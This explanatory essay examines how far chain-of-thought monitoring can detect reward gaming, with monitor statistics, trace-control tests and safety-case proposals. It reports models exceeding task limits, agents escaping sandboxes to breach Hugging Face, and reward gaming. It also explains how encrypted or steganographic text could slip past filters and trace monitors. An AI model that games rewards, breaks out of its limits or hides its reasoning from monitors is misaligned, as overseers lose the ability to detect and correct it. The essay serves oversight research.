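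A trace that doesn't mention gaming is much weaker evidence than one that does. Even a trace that states the rules correctly is little evidence that the policy followed them. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them.

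A clean trace is evidence of honesty only to the extent that gaming would have shown up in it. For that to happen, the policy must need written reasoning for that kind of gaming, the text must mean what it appears to mean, the monitor must be able to follow it, and training must not have shaped it to get past the monitor.

### Testing the assumptions

An auditor can test whether a kind of gaming needs written reasoning by giving the policy tasks with a known exploit, suppressing its trace and checking whether it still uses the exploit. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a safety argument that starts with a similar test. Developers would first show that a model has no dangerous capabilities without its trace, and then that monitoring can detect any dangerous capabilities that the trace enables.

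Simple gaming will often fail this test, because a table of ten answers takes little reasoning. Harder misbehaviour can fail it too. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at its highest reasoning settings contained tool calls but no reasoning text. A result for one model also may not hold for the next. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI researchers who compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer ones increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps, partly because developers want to save computation.

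It is hard to test whether a trace accurately reports the policy's reasoning, because nobody has a separate record of that reasoning to compare it with. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short or corrupted them to see whether the final answer changed. Zhou and Tao explain that this separates reasoning the answer depends on from reasoning that only appears in the trace. It doesn't show that the trace is complete.

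Another test measures how well a model can change its trace on request, for example by answering a genetics question without ever writing "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the models tested in March 2026 managed this less than 10% of the time. OpenAI took this as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By September, some models had more control. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

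A model that can alter its trace might never do so to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. But one reason to trust a clean trace was that models could not control their traces, and that reason largely no longer applies to Astra.

An auditor can test the monitor on episodes known to involve gaming, but Yan and Hewitt found that the result depends heavily on the policy's training. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues use three types of test, in which a monitor has to detect the effect of a change to the prompt, the process by which the model reached its answer, or a property of the outcome. Even a broad set of tests measures the catch rate only for gaming that somebody thought to include.

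Evidence about how training shaped a reasoning trace has to come from the developer's records. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers not to train traces to "look nice", all else being equal. Developers have accidentally gone against this advice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, the language models that graded answers also had access to the reasoning, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

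Models may learn to obscure their reasoning traces even if no grader sees them. Zhou and Tao cite work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which training on outputs alone had this effect, which carried over to other tasks.

### How much a clearance is worth

Suppose a policy games its reward in 2% of episodes, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The table compares the results over 10,000 episodes if the monitor catches 90% of the gaming and if it catches only 40%.

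| | Catches 90% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed episodes flagged | 180 | 80 |
| Gamed episodes cleared | 20 | 120 |
| Honest episodes flagged | 98 | 98 |
| Honest episodes cleared | 9,702 | 9,702 |
| Share of cleared episodes that are gamed | 0.2% | 1.2% |

An alarm is strong evidence of gaming with either monitor, multiplying the odds by 90 with the better one and by 40 with the worse one. A clearance divides the odds by about 10 with the better monitor, but only by about 1.7 with the worse one. The value of an alarm depends mostly on how rarely the monitor flags honest work, while that of a clearance depends on how much gaming the monitor misses.

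An auditor can't tell from the number of alarms which monitor they have. The worse monitor raises 178 alarms. An auditor who believes it catches 90% of gaming would conclude that the policy games in only 0.9% of episodes, and that about 0.09% of the cleared episodes are gamed. The true share of cleared episodes that are gamed is nearly fourteen times higher. The auditor underestimates it because the gaming that the monitor misses raises no alarms, which makes the policy look better.

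Experts can expose the error by checking a random sample of cleared episodes. If 1.2% of cleared episodes are gamed, a sample of 300 has about a 97% chance of including at least one.

### Inputs not yet seen

The 0.2% figure applies to a particular mixture of tasks. If the policy moves to tasks where it games its reward half the time, and the monitor's error rates stay the same, about 9% of the episodes it clears will be gamed. The error rates may also change, since new tasks can bring new exploits.

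Even a perfect monitor reading complete and accurate reasoning traces would not prove that a policy never games its reward. Suppose an agent games only when a request carries a valid digital signature. On ordinary requests it does honest work and can describe it truthfully, so the monitor is right to clear those episodes. Like any other sample of ordinary episodes, they provide no evidence about how the agent handles signed requests.

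A monitor can still protect users on new inputs if it reads each episode before anyone relies on the result. The developer then doesn't have to predict how the policy will behave on every possible request. But clearing each episode depends on the same assumptions about the trace, and an input that leads the policy to game its reward may also change how it writes its reasoning.

### When the filter has less computing power

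Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on what a filter that uses little compute can detect. Their filter reads each prompt before it reaches a language model and tries to block those that would produce a harmful answer. They assume the filter is much faster than the model, because a developer with an equally capable, trusted filter could use it instead of the model.

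For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones. The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In the version Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes.

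For example, suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77, and the puzzle is to square 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and someone who knows the primes can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16, the same answer. With large primes and a billion squarings, this shortcut takes only a few thousand multiplications. Without the primes, nobody knows a substantially faster method than doing the squarings one after another, even with many processors.

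An attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the instruction and follow it, but the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the encrypted bits from random ones.

The attacker also has to make these bits look like an ordinary prompt. A language model writes by choosing each word at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the attacker runs a harmless prompt generator and uses the encrypted bits as its random numbers. If "please" has a one in four chance of coming next, the attacker might write it when the next two bits are 00 and a different word otherwise. The resulting prompts look just like the generator's usual ones, but anyone with a copy of the generator can recover the bits from the words.

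The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter can't use the model's weights. It also assumes a model that decodes hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues admit this is contrived, but argue that weaknesses that first seemed artificial have often led to real attacks. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the theorem doesn't need its original limit on the filter's speed, and every polynomial-time filter fails.

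They also prove that an efficient filter on the model's answers cannot distinguish some harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. In this proof, though, an answer counts as harmful if it hides a puzzle whose solution is a harmful message, and solving the puzzle takes exponentially longer than running the model. It is hard to think of a kind of reward gaming whose harm depends on such a computation.

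### From prompts to traces

These theorems are about prompts and answers, and only partly apply to reasoning traces. They assume that the monitor has less computing power than the policy, which is realistic because developers usually want a monitor that costs less to run. But a monitor can learn more from a trace than from a prompt. The model in the main proof has to do a long series of squarings, each using the previous result. A transformer can't do that in one forward pass, so it would have to write out the steps or run a program. A monitor might find either suspicious even if it couldn't solve the puzzle itself.

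A policy that hid its own reasoning would be both the sender and the reader of the message, so it would not need a puzzle. It could use a secret key stored in its weights, as in the shared-key version of the theorem. A monitor that saw only the trace could then fail even if it had any polynomial amount of computing time. An auditor with access to the weights might find the key, unless somebody had obfuscated the network.

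Under standard cryptographic assumptions, ordinary-looking text can hide content that no efficient algorithm can detect without the key. The maximum length of the hidden message depends on how unpredictable the text is. If each token carries one bit of randomness, a 2,000-token trace can hide at most about 2,000 bits, or 250 characters of plain text, which is enough for a short plan.

Hiding content this way is also harder in practice because, in a deployed language model, separate software normally draws the random numbers that select each token. To control the choice, the network would have to give one token nearly all the probability, even where several would normally be plausible. A monitor with access to the probabilities might detect this, but one with access only to the text would not.

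None of this shows that models produce text with hidden messages without being trained to, and whether they do remains an open question. OpenAI has seen no sign of it in Astra, but a search of the text could not find well-hidden content. Astra's control over its trace is not evidence of hidden messages, because leaving out a word is far easier than encoding a plan.

An indirect test is to have another model paraphrase the trace before the policy continues. If the policy then does worse even though the meaning is unchanged, the original wording may have carried information that a reader couldn't see. Paraphrasing can also disrupt a hidden message, but it isn't guaranteed to. Ball and colleagues prove that if a *watermark*, a hidden mark of a text's origin, can survive a certain class of edits, then harmful prompts can also survive a filter that makes only those edits.

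### Traces in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Anthropic takes this definition from the UK's AI Safety Institute and thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. A safety case can instead include explicit assumptions about traces, with evidence for each.

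On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models, with safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their measures for alignment, containment and monitoring, which don't cover deployment. The guidelines say automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade trace monitors. Live monitoring should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm. The guidelines also call for removing exploitable tasks from the training data, strengthening the sandboxes and keeping tamper-proof transcripts, so a clean trace is never the only safeguard. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doubts that following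 all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

OpenAI's monitoring combines reasoning traces with other evidence. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes first look for patterns in the activations, reviewer models then read the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can examine the whole transcript. OpenAI tested this system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But many of those agents had written openly about what they were doing, so the replay provides little evidence about whether the system would detect gaming that leaves a clean trace.

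OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that effective monitoring depends on how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, spend four months testing claims that complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four of these claims, including that a monitor could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert the company's safeguards.
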